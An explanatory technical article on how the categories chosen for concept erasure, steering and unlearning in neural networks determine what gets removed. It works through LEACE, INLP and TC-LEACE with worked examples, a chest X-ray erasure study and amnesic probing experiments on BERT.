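# How the choice of categories determines what an intervention removes from a neural network

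## Interventions on concepts and the labels they rely on

Neural networks such as language models and image generators learn from data, and nobody specifies in advance what they will learn. Developers often want to remove some of it afterwards, such as a chatbot's knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus or an image generator's ability to imitate a living painter. Researchers have developed methods for this that change the network itself or the numbers it computes. Each method requires a person to define what is unwanted, and people do so using categories they already have, such as parts of speech, types of named entity, academic subjects or kinds of harm. If the network groups things differently, the method can remove too little or damage something that nobody meant to change.

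### What the methods do

A language model takes in words, converts them into long lists of numbers, and uses those numbers to produce words (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The list computed for one word at one stage, or "layer", of the network is called a *representation*. The representation of "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from that of "bank" in a sentence about loans.

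A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as noun or verb, from a network's numerical representations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, measures how far a representation extends along one direction. Much work on concepts assumes that networks store many of them as directions, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that some researchers contest this.

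*Concept erasure* changes representations, or the model itself, so that a labelled concept can no longer be read out or produced. If part of speech has been successfully erased, the noun–verb probe does no better than guessing. *Ablation* sets a direction or some other component to zero, or to a neutral value, to see what changes. For example, a researcher might zero the direction for plural nouns and check whether the model still writes "the dogs bark". *Steering* adds a direction while the model runs, so that adding a baseball direction makes the model respond to a request for a poem with one about baseball. Researchers can also swap one component for another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the experimenters suppressed an internal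 component tied to Texas and put in one tied to California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or behaviour. The developer supplies a *forget set* of examples that represent what the model should lose and a *retain set* that represents what it should keep. For example, the forget set might contain papers on virology and the retain set papers on the rest of biology.

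A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite representations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It turns a representation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each non-zero entry. Each entry is a *latent*, with an activation (how strongly it is present) and a direction. A typical example is a latent that becomes active on posts about baseball. To steer with a latent, Jørgensen and Hansen fix its activation at a chosen value, rebuild the representation, and add back what the autoencoder failed to capture, so that the rest of the representation is unchanged.

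Human categories do not directly shape the SAE's dictionary, but they enter after training, when someone has to label the latents in order to choose which to switch off. Usually a language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a short label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many latents whose automated labels did not match their behavior, either when active or when used for steering.

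Here, *feature* means a distinction that the model represents, whether or not humans have a name for it. A latent or a label may or may not correspond to a feature.

### From the labels to the check

These different methods share one procedure. Someone chooses a *label set*, which is a set of categories and a rule for assigning examples to them. They collect examples, fit something to them (a direction, a set of latents, or a change of parameters), apply it, and check the result. The check usually relies on the same labels.

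The steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, lays the whole procedure open, for 500 concepts. Each concept begins as a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A language model writes 72 responses that work the concept in, and 72 ordinary responses serve as the contrast. The simplest method in the comparison, difference-in-means, averages the representations of each group and subtracts:

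w = mean(positives) − mean(negatives)

Steering adds a multiple of the vector w to every representation. Wu and colleagues test detection on new positive examples that a language model writes from the same description. They test steering by asking a language-model judge how well the response incorporates the same concept.

The description is used both to fit the direction and to check it. New test examples show whether the direction fits only the training examples. Wu and colleagues also include harder contrasts, texts that use a related word in another sense, which show whether the direction merely tracks a word. Neither precaution tests whether the description itself was a good one.

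A made-up case with two numbers per representation shows what an erasure can leave in place. Ordinary words are at (0, 0), percentages at (2, 1) and sums of money at (2, −1). The first coordinate marks quantities in general, and the second separates percentages from money. Ordinals such as "third", which part-of-speech tagging mostly labels as adjectives, are at (2, 0). Someone who wants to erase "numbers" collects equal numbers of percentages and sums of money, computes w, and removes the component along w from every representation. A colleague does the same but happens to collect only financial text.

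| | Before | After erasure, balanced examples | After erasure, money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Percentages | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) |
| Sums of money | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Ordinals | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) |

Fitting the intervention on balanced examples makes the average representation of numbers identical to that of ordinary words. No linear probe for "number" can then beat a constant guess, a property called *linear guardedness*. But percentages still differ from money, and a probe for "percentage" would readily detect them. If the intervention is fitted only on financial text, percentages keep 80 per cent of their distance from ordinary words, yet a test for "number" drawn from the same financial text still detects nothing.

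The arithmetic behind this is short. If a share p of the positive examples are percentages, then

w = p × (percentages − ordinary words) + (1 − p) × (money − ordinary words),

where each name stands for that group's average. Nothing in the network sets p. The person who gathers the examples does, often without noticing.

The surviving percentages are a case of *under-removal*, where part of the intended concept survives because the labels or the fitted intervention missed it. The ordinals show *over-removal*, which is damage to something outside the intended concept that was correlated with the labels or shares features with them. Testing only whether "number" is still readable misses both errors.

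Other checks depend less on the label. Wu and colleagues also have the judge score fluency and instruction-following, which would reveal severe damage. The Dallas experiment depends on the label even less, because Sacramento is the capital of California whatever name the experimenters gave the component they swapped in. Šekrst and Geld value this kind of test because it keeps the explanation separate from the check on it. But the test needs a prompt with a predictable answer, and someone has to think of that prompt. A person who never thought of percentages as separate from money would be unlikely to write a test that separates them.

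### Too coarse, too fine, cross-cutting

Numbers also provide real examples of labels that don't match a model's features. The usual English part-of-speech tags include a single tag, CD, for all cardinal numbers, but Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, found separate clusters for percentages and sums of money in BERT, a language model from 2018. The tag is *too coarse* for such a model. An eraser fitted to it may remove what all numbers share but leave the distinctions among them, as in the table's balanced column.

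Labels for named entities err the other way. They keep percentages apart from other quantities, and Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, found that the representations of both BERT and ELMo, a slightly older model, group the numeric types together. Here the label is *too fine*: somebody who sets out to erase percentages alone will probably damage other quantities as well. How badly depends on the model. On a score where 1 means that the induced groups match the human label perfectly, "percent" got 0.60 in BERT and only 0.28 in ELMo. (BERT can appear in both examples without contradiction, since percentages and money may form separate clusters inside a larger group of numbers. Whether a label is too coarse or too fine depends partly on the grain at which the intervention works.)

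Michael and colleagues also found a *cross-cutting* case. The entity labels separate cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but in both models the small cardinals, up to roughly seven, are grouped with the ordinals rather than with the larger cardinals. An intervention fitted to "cardinal" can therefore remove both too much and too little. If most of the examples are small numbers, it may harm "third" and leave "4,600" nearly intact. Splitting the label into smaller cardinal classes would help with the large numbers, but it would not separate "three" from "third".

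Jørgensen and Hansen offer a rough way to spot some mismatches between SAE latents and human labels. For each latent and label, they calculate precision (the share of the latent's active texts that carry the label) and recall (the share of labelled texts on which the latent is active). High precision with low recall suggests that the latent covers a subcategory, so the label is too coarse for it. Low precision with high recall suggests that the latent is broader than the label. Middling values on both are equally consistent with a cross-cutting label and with a latent that has little to do with the label.

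### Whether human categories are good enough

Researchers disagree about how much these mismatches matter. On one view, human categories are imperfect but useful for understanding and controlling a model, and AxBench looks like good evidence for this. Its detection score runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking. Difference-in-means directions, fitted to labelled examples, averaged 0.942. SAE latents picked by their automated names averaged 0.695, but that rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latents. The dictionary already contained useful latents, but human labels were needed to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen found something similar with steering. They matched latents to the topic tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave their own posts. The latents then steered nearly as well as a standard light form of retraining,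 though still less well than asking the model in a prompt.

The detection scores are weaker evidence than they look because they come from a same-label check, and a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. A method can also detect a concept well but control it poorly. Linear probes scored 0.940 on detection but 0.098 on steering, which is scored from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.894 on steering.

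Better support comes from an experiment scored without human categories. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a representation in English and a second copy to rebuild the representation from that description alone. The rebuilt versions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing words miss most of what a model represents. However, the descriptions sometimes included invented details, and Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can carry enough information to identify a representation while misdescribing what it does. The descriptions were also several phrases long, whereas interventions mostly rely on a fixed list of a few dozen tags, which may not capture everything that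 free English prose can.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take the opposite position. They picture human and machine concepts as two spaces that overlap only in part, and they suspect that even the shared concepts would differ on close inspection. On this view, a model's "sentiment" deserves its own word, partly to stop researchers from assuming that it matches theirs. They propose making such words, or *neologisms*, by adding a new entry to a model's vocabulary and training it on examples of the concept while the rest of the model stays frozen.

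The paper states as a premise that humans and machines have different concepts. Its best evidence is an earlier study that extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to the strongest human players and useful enough to learn. But language models learn mostly from human writing, so we should expect their concepts to be closer to ours than AlphaZero's are.

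In the follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word to mean "single-sentence" and then asked Google's Gemma model for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the phrase also shortened replies from Gemini, another Google model. Few people would guess that "lack" means "short", but brevity is an ordinary human concept, so the experiment found an odd word for a familiar idea.

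Language models' categories only partly match human ones. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They grouped the items by each model's representations and measured how well the groups agreed with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A typical model scored about 0.55 at best. Within categories, human ratings of how typical an item is (a robin is a more typical bird than most) correlated poorly with the models' geometry, at less than 0.2 for most models. This could matter for interventions, because people who collect examples of a concept tend to think of typical ones, which may not be central in the model's representations.

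Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also answer the objection that we already have all the words we need. They grant that a long enough description might capture any concept, but reply that a concept without a short name is awkward to use, just as it would be awkward to talk about houses without the word "house". Their concession matters for choosing labels, because a clumsy description can still define a forget set.

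*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability methods mostly find what humans can already name, because probes need labels and steering directions need contrasts that somebody has chosen. The success of these methods is therefore poor evidence that the network contains little else. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a missing concept might be detected. Such a concept can create relations among the known concepts that no arrangement of those concepts makes consistent. The paper reports these contradictions in real language and vision models, and adding the missing concept to an interpretable model brought that model's geometry closer to the machine's.

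The two camps differ in practice over the remedy. "Percentage" and "sum of money" are everyday English, so anyone who knows about the split can replace the CD tag with finer labels. If a model relies on features that no available description fits, relabelling will not capture them, and researchers would have to locate those features by their effects before targeting them. Pierucci and colleagues leave open whether trained models contain such features.

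## What erasure theory guarantees for a given set of labels

An eraser needs labels, even if some of a network's features have no name. If the eraser only has to stop linear probes from predicting those labels, a few lines of algebra show what it can remove with a given set of labels and what it must leave behind.

### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a checkable condition for linear guardedness. The definition involves a representation X with d coordinates and a label Z with k possible classes. Z is one-hot, meaning it is a list of k entries with a 1 for the example's class and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe computes b + MX, where b is a constant and M is a table of weights. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no choice of b and M gives a lower expected loss than the best constant alone. The usual losses for training classifiers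 are convex.

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat the best constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class average. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the individual outputs in a class with their average never raises a convex loss. So if all classes share one average, no linear probe does better than the best constant guess. Conversely, if a constant guess is the best available, no small change to the probe's weights can lower the loss. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, this forces the class averages to be equal.

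The same condition can be written as a covariance:

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

When the averages are equal, every coordinate of the representation therefore has zero covariance with every class. Let Σ_XZ be the table of these covariances, with one column per class.

This condition depends only on the class averages. Two classes can have the same average even if one forms a single tight cluster and the other forms two clusters on either side of it.

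### Building the eraser

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) meets this condition with the smallest change to the representations. Belrose and colleagues consider erasers of the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix. After such an eraser is applied, the covariance with the label is PΣ_XZ, so P has to send every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do that, including the zero matrix. LEACE uses the one that minimises E‖r(X) − X‖², the average squared distance between old and new representations.

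To find it, first subtract the average and "whiten" the data, which means multiplying by a matrix W that makes all coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In these coordinates some directions covary with the label and the others do not. Because the two sets are uncorrelated, the second set is no help in reconstructing the first, and the best course is to drop the first set completely and leave the second alone. Then undo the whitening:

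r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

Here Q projects onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ reverses W.

The whitening step can make the edit smaller. Suppose that x₁ and the label z are independent coin flips, each −1 or +1, and that x₂ = x₁ + z. Only x₂ carries information about the label. Setting x₂ to zero erases the label with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, the best guess at x₂ that does not involve the label, and the mean squared change is 1. LEACE remains optimal however one weights the directions when measuring distance. So if LEACE does damage, the cause is usually the choice of labels or the restriction to linear probes, since no other eraser of this form can remove the same labels with a smaller edit.

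### How many directions a label set can remove

Column j of Σ_XZ is P(Z = j) × (μⱼ − μ), where μⱼ is the average of class j and μ is the overall average. Adding up all the columns gives

Σⱼ P(Z = j)μⱼ − μ = 0,

because the overall average is the weighted average of the class averages. Any one column therefore follows from the others, and at most k − 1 of them are independent. With k labels, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. A yes-or-no label removes one direction, even from a representation with hundreds of dimensions, and the 18 coarse part-of-speech tags that Belrose and colleagues used removed 17 from BERT.

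*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes removing few dimensions as an advantage, because the rest of the representation stays intact. This is true if the labels match the model's features. But if the model represents a concept with twenty independent distinctions and the label set has two classes, at least nineteen of those distinctions survive.

For example, suppose concept A has two subtypes, A1 at (1, 1) and A2 at (1, −1), each with a quarter of the data, and B is at (−1, 0) with the other half. The overall average is (0, 0).

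| | Before | After erasing with labels A, B | After erasing with labels A1, A2, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A2 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With two labels, the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the columns of Σ_XZ are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Both columns lie on the first axis, so LEACE removes only that axis. As with percentages and sums of money earlier, no linear probe can now separate A from B, but the two subtypes remain fully separable. A nonlinear classifier can still tell A from B, because the absolute value of the second coordinate is 1 for every A and 0 for every B. Two units of an ordinary neural network can compute that value, so a later layer of the same model could do it.

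With three labels, the columns are (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.5, 0). They sum to zero, and two of them are independent, so LEACE removes both axes and maps all three points to (0, 0).

A guarantee for the fine labels also covers the coarse one. The covariance for "A" is the sum of the covariances for "A1" and "A2", so it is zero if both of those are zero. The same holds for any category formed by merging fitted classes. The guarantee does not extend from a coarse label to the finer ones within it, or to a category that takes only some of the examples from each fitted class.

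Fine labels also help when the proportions of the subtypes change. Suppose somebody erases A versus B on balanced data and then applies the eraser to texts in which A1 is nine times as common as A2. The average of A after erasure is now (0, 0.8), while B is still at (0, 0), so a linear probe can tell them apart again. If the eraser had used all three labels, A1, A2 and B would have the same average, so A and B would still have equal averages whatever the proportions of A1 and A2.

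Erasing finer labels removes more directions, along with whatever else the model stores along them. In the example, nothing is left. Finer labels also leave fewer examples per class, which matters because the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data, error in the estimated averages leaves a small difference between the classes. He, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the square of this difference grows with the number of dimensions, shrinks with the number of examples, and hardly depends on how strong the original signal was.

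### Signal within groups and between groups

Labels are often correlated with information the user wants to keep. He et al. study this with a medical example. A hospital shares an image model's representations of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. But doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two are correlated.

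Let Z be 1 for patients with a tube, and let G be 1 for patients with a collapsed lung. Write q for the share of patients with a collapsed lung, ρ₁ and ρ₀ for the share of patients with tubes in each diagnosis group, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the groups' average representations. Write c₁ and c₀ for the covariance between representation and tube inside each group. The law of total covariance gives

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

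The first two terms are the signal within groups, the differences between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. The last term is the signal between groups, which exists only because tubes are more common in one group and the two groups look different.

LEACE makes the left side zero for the whole population. Suppose that tubes and collapsed lungs are associated (ρ₁ ≠ ρ₀) and that the erased representations still have a linear signal for the diagnosis (μ₁ ≠ μ₀). Then the last term is not zero and the within-group terms must cancel it, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. Some linear signal for the tube must therefore remain among patients with the same diagnosis. Conversely, if both within-group terms are zero, the left side is not zero. He and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 paper that no eraser can achieve both global and within-group linear guardedness unless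 it destroys the linear signal for the task.

In the hospital's data, about 88 per cent of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, against 11 per cent of the others. A linear score that is 1 for every collapsed lung and 0 for everybody else would average 0.88 over patients with tubes and 0.11 over the rest, and linear guardedness requires these averages to match. For the diagnosis to still make a difference of 1 in both groups, the score of everyone with a tube has to drop by 0.77 relative to everyone without one. An untreated collapsed lung keeps its score of 1, while a treated one falls to 0.23, not far above a healthy patient without a tube. The eraser cancels the difference between the two groups' averages by adding a difference between patients with the same diagnosis.

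G in the equation can be any division of the examples, including one that the model represents but nobody has labelled. An eraser fitted to a label removes a blend of the label's signal within each of the model's groups and the difference between the groups. Some of the label's signal can survive even when the label is not associated with the groups. In the purest case of a cross-cutting label, the label shifts representations one way in half of the groups and the opposite way in the other half. These shifts can cancel in the overall average, leaving LEACE nothing to remove.

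### Erasing within each group

The equation also suggests a different target. Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, is He and colleagues' variant that removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the between-group term alone. It is LEACE with a different set of labels. If someone labelled the four combinations of tube and diagnosis, ordinary LEACE could remove up to three directions and would erase the diagnosis as well. TC-LEACE removes at most two of those, the tube signal in each diagnosis group. The remaining covariance is

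Cov(X′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × Cov(X′, G),

where X′ is the erased representation. This is just the association that anyone who knows the diagnosis could already infer.

He and colleagues compared the two erasers on 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, using representations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The scores in the table are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

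| Classifier's task | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tube within diagnosis groups (linear or neural) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detect tube within diagnosis groups (linear only) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect tube without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detect collapsed lung (linear) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect collapsed lung (neural) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

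LEACE passed two common audits. In the first, a linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, scored exactly 0.5. LEACE guarantees this score on that data, so the result is no evidence about new patients. The second audit tests whether a classifier can beat the diagnosis alone at predicting who has a tube. The diagnosis alone scores 0.886, and the best attack on the erased representations scored 0.804. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help, a classifier still scored 0.771 at detecting tubes.

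That figure mixes three effects. LEACE does not guard against nonlinear classifiers, it treats all patients as one population, and He and colleagues fitted it on some patients and tested it on others. The linear score of 0.606 excludes the first effect. He and colleagues excluded the third by refitting the erasers on the same representations they were protecting. After LEACE, a linear classifier then scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. Treating all patients as one population therefore raises a linear classifier's score roughly 0.03 to 0.06 above chance. Most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.771 appears only with a nonlinear classifier.

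These shares are not additive. In the refitted test, TC-LEACE also lowered a neural network's score within diagnosis groups to 0.655, compared with 0.740 for LEACE, so the choice of population matters for nonlinear classifiers too.

The second test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". He and colleagues tried 85 pairs of attributes on four image models, using one attribute as the task and hiding the other. Averaged over the pairs, LEACE left between 91.5 and 97.3 per cent of the within-group leakage, measured as the AUROC above 0.5. Most of this leakage remained because LEACE does not stop nonlinear classifiers, which it was not designed to do. A neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903 after LEACE with no grouping at all, about the same as the 0.860 to 0.900 within groups. Most of the pairs are only weakly associated, but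 the theorem's own effect does appear in the linear scores. For one of the models, CLIP, a linear classifier that knew the task label had an average AUROC of 0.579, which rose to 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

TC-LEACE mainly helps preserve performance on the task. On the X-rays, it cut the loss in linear detection of collapsed lungs from 0.176 to 0.042. LEACE had made treated collapsed lungs much harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the arithmetic above, and TC-LEACE did not. On CelebA, the benefit was small and concentrated in strongly associated pairs. It failed the planned significance test once He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, so the case for TC-LEACE rests mostly on one pair of labels at one hospital.

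In return, TC-LEACE gives up guardedness for the population as a whole. Someone who does not know the diagnosis can detect tubes better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.857 against 0.804). TC-LEACE also needs examples of every combination of the two labels. Patients with a tube but no collapsed lung were rare, so the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 of them. This is probably why the linear classifier did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. Someone also has to name the grouping in advance, which is easy for a diagnosis but harder for a distinction that only the model makes.

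Removing a label carelessly can make it easier to detect. He and colleagues also tested a published method that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes. This difference includes the difference between diagnosis groups, so the method shifts patients with tubes along the collapsed-lung direction, away from other patients with the same diagnosis. Within diagnosis groups, a neural network's score for detecting tubes rose from 0.877 on the original representations to 0.944 after the subtraction.

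### Why trained probes pick up other features

LEACE works directly from class averages. Older methods, such as iterative nullspace projection (INLP), train a probe to predict the label and remove the direction the probe uses, often repeating this many times. They assume that the probe relies only on the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even in very favourable conditions.

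Kumar and colleagues consider a representation in which some coordinates belong to the concept and others belong to a task that the user wants to keep. The concept's coordinates alone predict its label with 100 per cent accuracy, so a probe gains no accuracy by using any others. They assume a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Under mild conditions, logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if training continues long enough.) They show that this probe will still put some weight on the task coordinates if those agree with the label for the examples nearest the boundary.

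Four invented points, each written as (task feature, concept feature), show why. Positive examples of the concept are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and negative examples are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The concept feature alone separates them perfectly. The task feature averages zero in both classes, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. If a probe uses only the concept feature, the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary. If it weights both features equally, all four are at a distance of about 1.41, so training favours the second probe for its wider margin.

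Removing that probe's direction sends (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, (0, 0), so the task feature can no longer distinguish them. The other two examples move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), where they still reveal the concept. This single step therefore causes both over-removal and under-removal. It also mixes the features. The first coordinate now averages −1 for positive examples and +1 for negative ones, so a task classifier that uses only this coordinate now depends on the concept, which it did not before.

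Kumar and colleagues show that each further projection generally shrinks the representation, and that enough of them can destroy all the information in it. In experiments on real and synthetic text data, INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation between task and concept increased, until the task classifier was guessing at random. Even when a classifier did not use the concept at all, the method either made it start using the concept or made it less accurate. A drop in performance after such a removal therefore does not prove that the model was using the concept.

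The theorem shows that the probe will tilt but not by how much, which depends on the data and on details of training. LEACE avoids this problem in the four-point example because the class averages, (0, 2) and (0, −2), differ only in the concept feature, so LEACE leaves the task feature unchanged. But if the task feature were correlated with the label on average, and not only near the boundary, the class averages would differ in that feature too. LEACE would remove that difference, which is the between-group term.

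### What perfect erasure would add

A stronger goal is to make the erased representation statistically independent of the label, so that no classifier of any kind can recover it. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, ask how much else can survive. If I(X′; X) is the information that the erased representation X′ keeps about the original, and the label is A, then perfect erasure implies

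I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the label is known, so perfect erasure can keep at most the variation within each class.

For the three-point example, the limit is half a bit. Someone who knows that an example is an A still needs one bit to tell A1 from A2, someone who knows that it is a B needs nothing more, and each case occurs half the time. A randomised eraser can reach this limit by sending A1 to one value, A2 to another, and each B to one of the two by a coin toss. A and B then produce both values equally often, so not even a nonlinear classifier can tell them apart. But anyone who knows that an example is an A can still tell from the value whether it is A1 or A2. Perfect erasure removes the nonlinear information about the label that LEACE left, but the subtypes survive because the method is designed to keep everything that the labels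 do not cover. A better eraser will not help someone who wants to remove A1, because they need a label that separates A1 from A2.

An eraser without randomness cannot do this. It has to send every B to a single value, so it must send every A there too. Methods of this kind therefore need an assumption that rules the example out. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress a representation and a second to rebuild it from the compressed version plus the label. They prove that if the rebuilding is exact and the compressed version is independent of the label, the compressed version retains all the other content. The proof assumes that this other content is itself independent of the label, which means that each kind of content is equally common in every class. Subtypes that exist under only one label violate this assumption.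 Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation then cannot both be achieved, though in their simulations small violations caused only small losses. Their guarantee also applies to the ideal solution, which training may not find.

Perfect erasure also faces the conflict between global and within-group erasure. He and colleagues prove that if an erased representation is fully independent of an attribute but still has information about a task associated with that attribute, it must contain some information about the attribute within the task's groups. This can also happen when the task and the attribute are not associated. Suppose they are two independent coin flips, and the erased representation records only whether they match. The representation alone gives no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the attribute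 exactly.

In practice, nonlinear erasers have weaker guarantees or make the representation less useful. One approach maps the representations into a richer space and applies a linear eraser there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this guards only against classifiers that are linear in that space. The paper's own method reduces a general measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute in many small steps. The results show a trade-off between hiding the attribute and keeping the representation useful. The trade-off was milder for more capable language models, whose representations separate the attribute more from the information needed for the task.

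Erasing one label can also remove information about another, as experiments on biographies labelled by gender and profession show. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT representations so that linear probes could not recover it, and the accuracy of a linear profession classifier fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Saillenfest and Lemberger tried to hide gender from neural networks as well. Their eraser reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4 to 55.9 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent of random guessing, but it kept only 150 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. Some loss was unavoidable, because men and women are unevenly spread across professions and a representation that reveals a person's profession also reveals something about their gender. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a label from every nonlinear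 classifier without damaging the other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated, because a network could in principle store the label in encrypted form.

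## Experiments that erase parts of speech and entity types

We can work out from theory which directions an eraser removes for a given set of labels, but we need experiments to learn what a network does with those directions. Researchers have run such experiments by erasing grammatical information inside language models and measuring how well the models still predict words. Parts of speech suit this kind of experiment because linguists tag them at more than one level of detail, so researchers can erase the same property once with coarse labels and once with fine ones.

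### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) began this line of work in *Amnesic Probing* by objecting that an ordinary probe can show that a representation contains part of speech, but not that the model uses it. They proposed removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task.

The experiments tested BERT, which represents each word as 768 numbers at every layer and predicts words from the last layer. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT only had to preserve it through the layers. It predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly. In a harder version, a mask hid the word, and BERT had to predict it from the rest of the sentence, with 57.0 per cent accuracy.

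To remove the labels, Elazar and colleagues used INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), mainly to take gender bias out of representations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label. With k classes, the probe has a table of weights C with k rows, one for each class.
2. Replace each representation x with x − C⁺Cx, where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C. This deletes the part of x that lies along the rows of C, up to k directions in all, and leaves the probe with nothing to go on.
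3. Train a new probe on what remains. It usually finds the label again along other directions, so delete those too.
4. Stop when a new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
5. Pass the remaining representations to BERT's output layer and measure word prediction.

INLP targets only linear probes. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word representations, 35 rounds of INLP cut a linear probe's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent.

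Deleting hundreds of directions would harm almost any model, whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions as a control. Only damage beyond what the random deletion causes is evidence that BERT uses the label.

The experiments used six label sets. Fine part-of-speech tags distinguish singular from plural nouns and one verb form from another, whereas coarse tags mark only broad classes such as noun and verb. Dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Entity types include people, dates and sums of money. The other two label sets mark where phrases begin and end. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting a word that is included in its input. Without any removal, accuracy is 94.0 or 94.1 per cent, depending on the dataset.

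| Label set | Classes | Rounds | Directions | Accuracy after INLP (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 41 | 18 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 45 | 13 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 12 | 22 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity types | 19 | 7 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 2 | 18 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 2 | 11 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

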